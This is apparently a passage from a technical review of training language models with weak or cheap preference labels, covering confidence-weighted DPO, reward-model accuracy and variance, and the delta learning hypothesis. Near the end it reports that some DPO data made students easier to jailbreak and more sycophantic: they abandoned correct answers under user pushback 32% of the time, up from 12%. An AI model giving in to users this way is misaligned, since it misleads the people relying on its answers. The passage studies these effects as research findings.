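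Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, use that information to weight the pairs. Their labeller gives each response a score $s$, and the loss on each pair is multiplied by

$$C = 2\,\sigma(s_w - s_l) - 1$$

where $s_w$ is the score of the response the labeller prefers and $s_l$ the score of the other. If the two scores are equal, $C = 0$ and the pair has no effect. A gap of 1 gives a weight of 0.46, and a gap of 3 gives 0.91. One pair in the dialogue data consisted of two replies that both read "You're welcome", and its weight was 0.03.

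If the labeller's confidence is accurate, $\sigma(s_w - s_l)$ is the chance that the label is right, so $C$ equals $1-2\eta$ for that pair, the share of the preference that remains after the errors. Suppose that half of 1,000 labels are 90% likely to be right, half are 55% likely, and all of them concern the same preference. With equal weights, they carry as much information as about 200 correct labels. Weighting them by $C$, which is 0.8 for the first half and 0.1 for the second, raises this to about 325. Keeping only the confident half gives 320, but a developer who filters has to guess the confidence cutoff.

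Afzali and colleagues trained labellers with 125 million or 500 million parameters on 30% of the human labels. They then trained students on the other 70% of the pairs, using weighted labels from these weak labellers, and compared them with students trained by ordinary DPO on all the human labels. Each score is the share of prompts on which a gold reward model scored the trained student's response above that of its starting version.

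| Data | OPT-1.3B, all human labels | OPT-1.3B, 30% human labels | Qwen2.5-7B, all human labels | Qwen2.5-7B, 30% human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogues | 69.2% | 72.9% | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Helpful dialogues | 70.2% | 72.7% | 58.5% | 70.8% |
| Both kinds | 71.9% | 69.9% | 72.7% | 75.2% |
| Reddit summaries | 54.2% | 59.5% | 63.4% | 64.4% |

The weighted weak labels did better in seven of the eight comparisons. But each figure comes from a single training run, and the differences are not much larger than the paper's own inconsistencies. For OPT-1.3B trained on human labels for both kinds of dialogue, the paper reports 71.5% in one place and 64.4% in another, apparently for the same set-up. The weighted student's 69.9% lies between the two. Each student also seems to have been compared with its own starting version, which had imitated its labeller's choices, so a student whose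 labeller produced a worse starting version would have had an easier test.

Other measurements avoid some of these problems. When Qwen2.5-7B students were compared directly, the one trained with weighted weak labels got the higher gold reward on more than half of the prompts in all four datasets. With GPT-4 as the judge, weighted DPO beat DPO trained on human labels by an average of 3 points for OPT-13B and 5 points for Qwen2.5-14B. Labelling 30% of these pairs by hand was probably about as good as labelling all of them, and may have been slightly better.

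The labeller still passes on errors in its own training labels. Afzali and colleagues added harmful dialogues with reversed labels to the human data that trained the labeller. As their share rose from 5% to 20%, the weighted student's score on harmless dialogues fell from 69.3% to 65.1%. Without the weights, the score fell further, from 70.1% to 62.2%. The weights offer only limited protection when the labeller assigns high confidence to a wrong label.

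### Why the dialogue and maths results differ

The experiments of Tao and Li and those of Ye and colleagues differed in several ways at once.

| | Dialogue and summaries | Maths, SQL and safe instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Weak labels against human labels | DPO on weak labels against no DPO |
| Best available labels | Crowd workers' choices | Correct or reference answers |
| Responses the labeller judged | Existing pairs from the dataset | The student's own new responses |
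| What the student imitated first | The labeller's choice from each existing pair | Answers written by a weak model |

Noise in the human labels used to measure the weak labels' accuracy explains much of the weak labels' success on dialogue. When Afzali and colleagues trained OPT-125M by Tao and Li's method, it agreed with the human labels only 52.1% of the time, compared with the 60.6% that Tao and Li report. Labels that were truly 52% accurate would carry almost no information. Yet across four sizes of OPT student, those trained on the weak labels averaged 61.2% on dialogues, compared with 59.9% for those trained on human labels. Either the weak labels were much better than the agreement rate suggests, or the human labels taught the students little that the gold model scores highly. On Reddit summaries, the weak labels did worse than the human labels, averaging 50.0%, which means no improvement,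 compared with 55.2%.

On maths problems, a weak model's labels are compared with answers that are always right, so each labelling mistake puts them at a disadvantage. This cannot fully explain DPO's failure, because DPO also failed on the safe-instruction task, where results were measured by which responses GPT-4o preferred.

A more likely cause is that the labellers in the maths, SQL and safety experiments had to judge unfamiliar responses. They had learned to tell correct answers from crude ones, but then had to choose between two answers from a stronger model, which might both be wrong. Tao and Li's labeller, by contrast, judged pairs from the same collection it had trained on. Afzali and colleagues tested how much this unfamiliarity matters by training Qwen2.5-3B on responses it wrote during training. The scores again measure how often the trained student beat its starting version.

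| Labeller and responses | Dialogues | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Weak labeller, existing pairs | 61.3% | 56.6% |
| Weak labeller, student's new responses | 55.1% | 46.2% |
| Separate reward model, student's new responses | 85.3% | 66.9% |

Training on new responses was the best option when the labeller was good and the worst when it was weak. On summaries, the weak labeller made the student worse. Elsewhere the paper gives higher scores for the weak labeller on existing pairs, 73.3% and 62.7%, which would make the drop even larger. A developer using a weak labeller on a student's new responses should therefore check the labeller's accuracy on those responses and probably retrain it as the student changes.

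Flawed demonstrations also made the maths task harder. The students in the dialogue experiments started by imitating reasonable replies and needed only a small change, whereas the maths students started with a weak model's wrong reasoning, which only a large change could remove. If the demonstrations are bad, weak comparisons are probably more useful for replacing them than for DPO.

Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time. A useful test would repeat the maths experiment with the same flawed demonstrations, but with a fixed set of response pairs similar to those the labeller was trained on. If DPO then improved the student, unfamiliar responses would be the main problem, and if it still failed, the flawed demonstrations would be.

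## Why the most accurate labeller is not always the best teacher

More accurate labellers usually train better students, but in several experiments the most accurate labeller trained a worse student than a less accurate one did. Accuracy does not measure the size of the gaps between scores, which determines how fast the student changes during reinforcement learning. It also counts all mistakes equally, although a student learns some of a labeller's mistakes and not others.

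### How well accuracy predicts the student

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B, each on data with a different share of flipped labels. Each model served in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as labellers. They then used each labeller for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and for best-of-n sampling, in which the language model generates n responses and the reward model picks one, without any training. They measured the improvement from each labeller as a share of the improvement that optimising for the gold model itself would have brought.

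The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems harsh for 0.75, but labellers of similar accuracy produced students of very different quality. With PPO, the most accurate labeller typically produced roughly the second-best student of the nine. These labellers differed mainly in how many randomly flipped labels their training data contained. Labellers with different biases might be harder to rank.

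Other studies report anything from a strong correlation to none. *RewardBench 2* found a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models for best-of-n, but a much looser relationship in 17 PPO runs. The student in those runs started with an average of 54.1 on nine tasks, and DPO on similar data raised it to 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores did worse, but all those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 and suited the student brought it to about the DPO level.

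*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter student with each of 17 reward models. The reward models' accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the students' results, while their accuracy on another benchmark, CARE, explained more than 60%. Both comparisons used the same reward models and students, so the difference came only from the choice of test pairs.

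Accuracy also predicts little when the candidate labellers are about equally accurate. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons, and found a correlation of only 0.37 between their accuracy on one benchmark and their students' performance. All the reward models scored between 73% and 76%, which left little variation to predict from. A score based on both accuracy and a check of the stated reasons had a correlation of 0.95, so some of the models were probably choosing the right response for bad reasons.

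### The accuracy paradox

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models train better students than highly accurate ones. The students were three sizes of T5, an older Google language model, trained on 3,853 ambiguous factual questions that called for long answers. Separate reward models scored the answers for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness.

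Chen and colleagues made reward models of different accuracy by stopping their training at different points. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They trained students on these reward models with PPO and graded the results with three other reward models. For all three tasks and all three student sizes, the best result came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy.

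The experiment is too weak to establish a general rule. The models that graded the students were 70% to 78% accurate, about the same as the best reward models tested, so they could easily misjudge a small difference between students. The settings list a single random seed. Chen and colleagues also picked out the top-performing runs, which tends to favour reward models in the middle of the accuracy range, because even if every reward model were an equally good teacher, chance would usually put one of the many others ahead of the single most accurate one.

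Stopping a reward model's training early also changes the average and spread of its scores, both of which affect PPO. The reward model that trained the best student gave more variable scores than the most accurate one on relevance and completeness, but less variable scores on factuality. Variability therefore cannot explain all of the results, but there is a good theoretical reason to think it matters.

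### A perfect ranking with almost no gradient

Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely when its score is above the student's current average, and less likely when it is below. In the simplest model, the student has one adjustable number, a logit, for each possible response $y$. If we leave out the KL penalty, training changes that number at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - \bar r\,\big]$$

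where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the student writes $y$, $r(y)$ is its score and $\bar r$ is the average score of the student's responses. If all the likely responses score about the same, every bracket is close to zero and the student hardly moves. Accuracy does not register this problem, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Suppose a student model writes good, fair and poor responses. One reward model ranks them perfectly but gives them nearly equal scores. Another ranks the poor response above the fair one, so it gets only two of the three pairs right.

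| Response | Share of output | True quality | Accurate model's score | Push on the logit | Less accurate model's score | Push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 40% | 0 | 0.50 | −0.003 | 0.1 | −0.056 |
| Fair | 40% | 0.5 | 0.51 | +0.001 | 0 | −0.096 |
| Good | 20% | 1 | 0.52 | +0.002 | 1 | +0.152 |

The less accurate model wrongly pushes the fair response down more than the poor one. Even so, the student's true average quality initially rises 28 times as fast as under the perfect ranking.

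Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this into a theorem about reward variance, the variance of the scores over the student's own responses to a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big]$$

The reward variance, $\mathrm{Var}[r]$, is 0.00006 for the accurate model in the example and 0.15 for the other. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is provably at least proportional to $\mathrm{Var}[r]^{-1/3}$, where the variance is measured before training and averaged over the training prompts. A thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times as long. The same limit applies to raising true quality as well as the reward model's score, and it holds for any language model that picks its tokens with the usual softmax function.

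They also prove that the simplified student, with one logit per response, can learn arbitrarily slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model and quickly from one that misranks almost every pair. The inaccurate model only has to score one good response far above all the others.

Multiplying the accurate model's scores by 50 would fix the problem in the table, so Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A model can still have low variance on that scale if most of its score range separates responses the student rarely writes.

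The problem also depends on using the scores themselves in training. If the two models in the table only labelled pairs for DPO, the size of their score gaps would not matter, and the accurate model would be the better labeller because all its labels would be right.

### Testing reward variance

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, using ArmoRM, a large public reward model, as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's labels, varying how many training pairs came from the student itself and how many from UltraFeedback, the existing collection of responses. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

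| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the student's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the student | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% from the student | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% from the student | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% from the student | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| None from the student | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
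| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model improved the student much more slowly than less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect models raised the ArmoRM score faster than training on ArmoRM directly. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

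The negative correlation overstates the case against accuracy because it includes a perfectly accurate model that the researchers deliberately gave low variance. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the sign can change with the choice of reward models. Among the five ordinary models, variance and accuracy on the student's own responses rise together, so the experiment does not show which of them helped. Only the low-variance model separates the two. It shows that low variance can make an accurate model a poor teacher, but not how often this happens in practice.

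### Why the best teacher depends on the student

Reward variance depends on what the student writes, so no ranking of reward models can hold for every student. For example, suppose one reward model gives 1 to fluent responses and 0 to garbled ones, while another gives 1 to correct responses and 0 to the rest. A weak student writes fluently half the time and correctly 1% of the time. The variance of a 0-or-1 score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of responses that score 1, so for this student the fluency model has a variance of 0.25 and the correctness model only 0.01. For a strong student that is fluent 99% of the time and correct half the time, the figures are reversed. Razin and colleagues prove a general version, in which each of two reward models trains one group of students quickly and another arbitrarily slowly.

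They found the same dependence with four public reward models, whose scores on the original RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that produced the largest true gain varied across students from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest RewardBench score, had the highest reward variance for every student. Training with it raised the reward it assigned the most, but it was too inaccurate for true quality to rise as much.

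*RewardBench 2* found a related mismatch when it used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B, a model that the Allen Institute for AI had built from Llama 3.1. Reward models built from Meta's own instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 often failed to improve this student, even when they topped the benchmark. Reward models trained on a different collection of prompts than the one used for PPO also did worse. The paper advises developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

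### Mistakes that speed up training

A labeller's mistake can even help the student. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies a case with one excellent response worth 1 point, one mediocre response worth 0.8 and many bad ones worth −1. Suppose the student writes the excellent response 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time. The average score is then −0.62. By the formula above, training pushes the student towards the mediocre response about 18 times as strongly as towards the excellent one, because the student writes the mediocre one more often. The student drifts towards the mediocre response and stalls when the average score is close to 0.8, because little is left to gain.

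If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, only the excellent response scores above average, and the student learns it directly. Shang and colleagues prove that the training time saved can be arbitrarily long when the excellent response is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes that the responses share no features. If learning the mediocre response also makes the excellent one more likely, learning the mediocre one first may do no harm.

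Other mistakes make little difference. If a reward model misranks two bad responses but scores both below the average for the student's responses, training generally makes both less likely. A wrong score on a response that the student almost never writes also hardly affects the outcome.

Shang and colleagues used this to develop an adjusted measure, harm-aware accuracy, which does not penalize a misranking if the reward model scores the rejected response below the average for the student's own responses. They trained four students of one to three billion parameters with 13 reward models each. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The effects the theory describes are real, but nobody has yet turned them into a reliable way to choose a reward model.

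### Which errors the student inherits

Gradients affect how fast a student learns from a labeller, which is separate from what it would learn given unlimited data and time. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) work out the latter exactly for a simple kind of student. The labels are numerical scores, and the student learns only how to weight a fixed set of features to minimise its squared error on them.

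Let $f$ be the true score and $f+e$ the labeller's score, so $e$ is the labeller's error. With unlimited data, the student ends up at the function closest to the labels among all those its features can express. Geometrically this is a projection, written $P$. It keeps the part of the labels within the student's reach and discards the rest. The student's average squared error is then

$$R = A + \lVert Pe\rVert^2, \qquad A = \lVert f - Pf\rVert^2$$

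where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ means the average squared value. $A$ is the error that would remain with perfect labels, because the features cannot fully express the truth. $\lVert Pe\rVert^2$ is the part of the labeller's error that the student can reproduce. For a weighted mixture of several labellers, $e$ is the weighted sum of their errors.

Even a patterned labelling error is harmless if the student cannot express the pattern. Suppose a labeller scores more harshly late in a session, and the responses arrive in random order. A student that sees only the text cannot reproduce this error, so the error averages out. But if the labeller prefers long responses and length is one of the student's features, the student learns that preference in full.

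Li and Cai's main example compares two pairs of labellers. Each pair has an average squared error of 5, and $A=2$ throughout. Their construction implies the following figures for a student trained on each labeller alone:

| Labeller | Its error | Part within the student's reach | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, first | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Pair 1, second | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| *Pair 1, average* | *5* | *1* | *3* |
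| Pair 2, first | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Pair 2, second | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| *Pair 2, average* | *5* | *4* | *6* |

In the first pair, the labeller with four times the error trains the student with half the error, so choosing the more accurate labeller would produce the worse student. In the second pair, the more accurate labeller does train the better student. The labellers' errors alone are not enough to tell which case applies. More generally, if we know only that a labeller's error is 5 and $A=2$, the student's error could be anything from 2 to 7.

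The formula also builds on an earlier explanation of why students can beat their labellers. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a single labeller and assumed that the student is able to express the truth, so $A=0$. They call the student's remaining squared error on the labels its misfit, and prove that

$$\text{student's true error} \;\le\; \text{labeller's true error} - \text{misfit}$$

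If error is measured as squared distance, and the labeller's error is 5 while the trained student still differs from the labels by 2, the student's true error is at most 3. The proof extends Pythagoras's theorem. The student is the closest point to the labels that training can reach, and the truth is also reachable. The lines from the student to the labels and to the truth therefore meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, so the squared distance from the labels to the truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances. For Li and Cai's student, the angle is exactly 90 degrees, so the student's error is lower than the labeller's by exactly the amount the student differs from the labels.

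A developer can measure misfit without true labels, but it is a reliable guide only if the student can nearly express the truth. When $A$ is large, part of the misfit is truth that the student has failed to learn. This happens with the second labeller in pair 1, whose student is worse than the labeller itself. Li and Cai prove that a developer generally cannot tell from unlabelled data alone which labeller is best for a student, so the choice requires some true labels or strong assumptions.

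Their formula covers only squared loss and students that respond linearly to the labels, so it does not apply to DPO, which uses a logistic loss and usually changes the whole network. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the single-labeller result to the cross-entropy loss common in classification, but only under restrictive assumptions about the set of functions the student can learn.

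Li and Cai's experiments are also entirely synthetic. In their purpose-built simulation, the rank correlation between a labeller's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when the errors were structured. Li and Cai leave open whether real labellers differ in this way.

### Where accuracy still counts

Despite these results, an inaccurate labeller is still a risky choice. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling, because only the order of the scores matters. In their reinforcement learning experiments, more accurate models typically reached a given true quality with less drift from the reference model. The imperfect models that led early on levelled off sooner, and longer training could reduce true quality through overoptimisation. A fast but inaccurate teacher is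 therefore most useful for a short training run.

Accuracy can predict training results better when the test pairs are well chosen. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy best predicted PPO results when it was measured on pairs of a very good and a middling response. For best-of-n, pairs of a middling and a poor response worked better. This makes sense because PPO pushes the student further, so the reward model has to tell good responses from better ones. Collecting more responses per prompt also improved the prediction, even with the same annotation budget.

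Testing a reward model on the student's own responses is less clearly worthwhile. Razin and colleagues found that models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the student's responses were poor teachers. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using the student's responses for testing. For PPO, the correlation was 0.65 with the student's responses and 0.61 with the original ones, a difference within the margin of error. For best-of-n, using the student's responses lowered the correlation from 0.75 to 0.64.

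Accuracy is therefore better for ruling out poor labellers than for choosing among good ones. If two labellers are within a few points of each other, a short training run with each, graded on trusted labels, tests them more directly than another accuracy benchmark.

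## Response pairs with a clear difference in quality

Label accuracy depends on the pair as well as the labeller. A developer can create pairs in which one response is clearly better, for example by taking one from a large model and the other from a small one. Even a rule that ignores the text and always prefers the large model's response will then usually be right. Some student models have improved by training on such pairs, although both responses were worse than what they could already write. However, tests with other models have given much smaller gains, and a student can learn anything that distinguishes the two sources, including their styles and faults.

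### Why a crude rule can be accurate

Consider the rule of always preferring the larger model's response. Suppose the quality gap between the two responses varies from prompt to prompt, following a normal distribution with mean $\Delta$ and standard deviation $s$. The rule is right whenever the gap is positive, so

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two models are equally good on average, the rule is right half the time. An average gap of half a standard deviation gives 69% accuracy, one standard deviation gives 84%, and two give 98%. The labeller is the same in each case, and only the pairs differ.

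*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) compared this rule with GPT-4o's judgements on responses from two small models, Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The rule and GPT-4o agreed on 80.5% of pairs, which is within the range of agreement rates for the AI judges described earlier. The rule also avoids paying for a judge, which cost about $10,000 for a dataset of similar size.

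### Learning from a difference alone

The delta learning hypothesis is that a student model can improve from the difference (the "delta") between two responses even if neither is better than what the student already produces. Imitating the better response would not help the student and might make it worse. Preference training instead moves the student in the direction from the worse response to the better one, and the student can end up better than both.

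Geng and colleagues first tested this by defining quality as something they could count, the number of bold section headings in a response. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write responses with an exact number of headings, then trained the same model on about 16,000 examples, either by imitation or with DPO.

| Training | Sections in preferred response | Sections in rejected response | Average sections afterwards |
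|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Imitation | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| Imitation | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| Imitation | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three sections lowered the number of sections it wrote, as expected. Training it to prefer three sections over two raised the number to 81.1. Reversing the preference nearly eliminated the headings, and training on pairs with the same number of sections had almost no effect, so the increase came from the difference within pairs and not from DPO in general.

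The result also shows that a trained model can go far beyond its training examples. No training response had more than three sections, but in one example the model put almost every word in bold. The DPO loss does not set three sections as a limit.

### Weak responses and stronger students

General quality is harder to control than headings, and the gains were much smaller. In one experiment, Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. They then used GPT-4's scores to decide which of the remaining responses was preferred. In another experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, so it never saw a preferred response better than its own. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

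| Student and data | Before | Imitation | DPO | DPO, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, weak UltraFeedback | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, weak UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, own responses over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 | 63.2 |

The contrast between imitation and DPO is convincing, especially on UltraFeedback, where imitation lowered the larger student's score by almost 8 points. The gains from DPO are less convincing because they average only 0.4 points, which could be partly chance. However, the reversed pairs lowered the score, as the hypothesis predicts.

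The largest test used Tulu 3, an open model whose developers had published their training data. Strong models wrote the responses in its preference data, and GPT-4o judged them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter student, so far trained only by imitation, but replaced all the responses. One small model wrote every preferred response, a smaller one wrote every rejected response, and no judge was used. With the 3-billion-parameter models, generating the data took about 6% as much computation as generating the original data.

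| Preference data | Average score of the model that wrote the preferred responses | Student's average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tulu 3 data | Various strong models | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap datasets matched the original's average score across 11 benchmarks. Its 0.4-point lead means little, because Geng and colleagues kept the best of several random seeds, as Tulu 3's developers had. The gains from training on it were uneven. AlpacaEval 2 accounted for more than a third of the total improvement, with a rise from 12.2 to 36.1. The competition maths score rose from 31.2 to 42.6, but the score on one of the two coding tests fell slightly.

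The recipe also worked on a different student model, OLMo-2-7B. It raised the model's average score from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 when the model was trained on its original preference data.

Better labels on the same responses did not improve the student. When GPT-4o relabelled the pairs from the 3B and 1.5B models, the student averaged 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 it reached with the size rule, which always prefers the 3B model's response. The two sets of labels disagreed on almost a fifth of the pairs, but the responses in most of those pairs were probably close in quality.

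### How large a gap, and how good a response

Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets, one for every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5. The student's performance rose with the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

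Better preferred responses helped the student more until they came from a model about as good as the student, but stronger ones hardly helped beyond that point. Preferred responses from the 1.5B model, which is much weaker than the student, gave smaller gains than expected from the gap alone. DPO with preferred responses from the 3B model improved the student more than imitating the 72B model did.

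Two of the 21 datasets made the student worse than it had been before DPO. In both, the 72B model wrote the preferred responses, and a 14B or 32B model wrote the rejected ones. During training, the student became less likely to write either response. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the student's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour. A rejected response should therefore be worse than the preferred one but not much better than the student's own.

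### Why two poor teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. Each input is a random point in a space of $d$ dimensions, and the classifier must predict which side of a boundary it lies on. A model is a direction in this space, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the correct direction $\theta^*$. A model at 36 degrees is 80% accurate, and one at 90 degrees is no better than chance.

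The proof follows what happens when a student learns to prefer one teacher's answers to another's:

1. On points where the teachers agree, the push towards one answer cancels the push away from the other. Only disagreements move the student.
2. Averaged over many points, the student moves along $\theta_c - \theta_r$, the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's, with both scaled to length 1.
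3. The part of this movement that points towards $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, where $\alpha$ is the cosine of a model's angle to $\theta^*$. It is positive whenever the better teacher really is more accurate, however poor both are.
4. The rest of the movement comes from the teachers' mistakes. It does harm mainly when it points the same way as the student's existing mistakes.

With $\alpha_0$ for the student's cosine, and $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ for the parts of the student's and teachers' directions perpendicular to $\theta^*$, early training improves the student if

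$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c-e_r\rangle$$

The left side is the useful signal, and the right side measures how much the teachers' mistakes reinforce the student's. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so the right side is usually close to zero. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

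The theorem guarantees an improvement but not a large one. If all three models' mistakes are perpendicular to one another, the best stopping point in this example raises the student's accuracy only from 80% to 80.2%, and training indefinitely lowers it to 57%. If the two teachers' mistakes point in the same direction, subtracting one teacher from the other removes most of those mistakes, and the student can reach about 87% if its own mistakes are unrelated to theirs. This favours pairing two models from the same family, which probably share many faults. Faults that only the better teacher has do not cancel, and the student moves towards them.

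### Faults that come with the better model

Tulu 3's safety scores may be an example. Qwen 2.5 3B is better than the 1.5B model on most tasks but easier to "jailbreak", or trick into answering harmful requests. It resisted 57.6% of attempts on average, compared with 71.1% for the smaller model. Training on that pair lowered the student's resistance from 90.1% to 74.7%, while the original Tulu 3 data lowered it to 79.1%. Geng and colleagues suggest that the size rule gave the wrong preference for this skill. That cannot be the whole explanation, because training on the Llama pair also lowered resistance, to 82.0%, even though the larger Llama model is more resistant than the smaller one. The prompts that all these datasets shared may also have contributed.

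Clearer evidence comes from Olmo 3, a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI trained with this method on a large scale. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved its reasoning models more after DPO on high-contrast pairs than directly after imitation training. For the 7-billion-parameter chat model, about half of the 260,000 preference pairs matched a preferred response from Qwen3-32B with a rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. For most of the others, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a larger pool of models.

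Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that this DPO stage made the model more likely to give in to users. They asked factual questions that the model answered correctly, objected to the answer, and counted how often it switched to a wrong one. The rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after.

The size-rule pairs caused most of the increase. Training on them alone gave a rate of 35%, while training on the judged pairs alone produced less than half of the original increase. Reversing the size-rule labels reduced the rate to 0.6%. Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and across 15 pairs of teachers, the ratio between the two teachers' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the student's rate. Larger models tend to give in more, so the correlation could partly reflect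 other effects of size.

Blank and colleagues found almost nothing in the data that looked like the problem. No example showed a model abandoning a correct answer under pressure, and the preferred responses agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not help. In principle, every label could have correctly identified the better response and the student would still have picked up the fault, so a check of label accuracy would not detect the problem.

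### Mixed results with other models

The strongest challenge to the recipe is *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026). It starts from a preference dataset in which several models wrote the responses and a model judged them. Curci and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from a single pair of models, always labeling the larger model's response as preferred. They repeated this with five pairs from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. They also tried a mixture of nine models, which they ranked by benchmark scores instead of using a judge. The table shows changes in the student's average over seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

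| Student | Many models, judged | One pair, size rule (average of five) | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

The single-pair gains are about as small as those in the Llama experiments. Curci and colleagues attribute them to shortcuts. Suppose a feature such as a bulleted list appears in a share $p_c$ of the larger model's responses and $p_r$ of the smaller model's. Someone who guesses the label from that feature alone, tossing a coin when both or neither response has it, is right with probability

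$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

Suppose the larger model uses lists 90% of the time and the smaller one 30%. Guessing that the response with a list came from the larger model, and choosing at random when both or neither has one, is right on 80% of pairs. More data from the same two models does not make this clue less reliable, but data from many models does, because the model that uses more lists is then sometimes preferred and sometimes rejected.

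The data contained strong clues of this kind. The larger model's response was longer in 82% of the Qwen3 pairs and 87% of the Gemma pairs. The OLMo pairs had no such length bias, but for one OLMo model pair, formatting alone was often enough to tell which model had answered a maths problem. During training, students learned to rank single-pair data much more accurately than judged data, yet improved less on the benchmarks. These results fit the explanation but do not prove it, because Curci and colleagues did not remove the clues and retrain.

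It is unclear why Geng and colleagues got much better results from the same idea. The lack of a length shortcut does not explain the difference. In their best dataset the preferred responses were slightly shorter on average, so the student could not succeed just by writing more, but the OLMo pairs had no length shortcut either and still produced poor results. The students were not too good to improve, because the judged data helped most of them considerably. The most direct test would be to train each study's students on the other's pairs, which neither study did.

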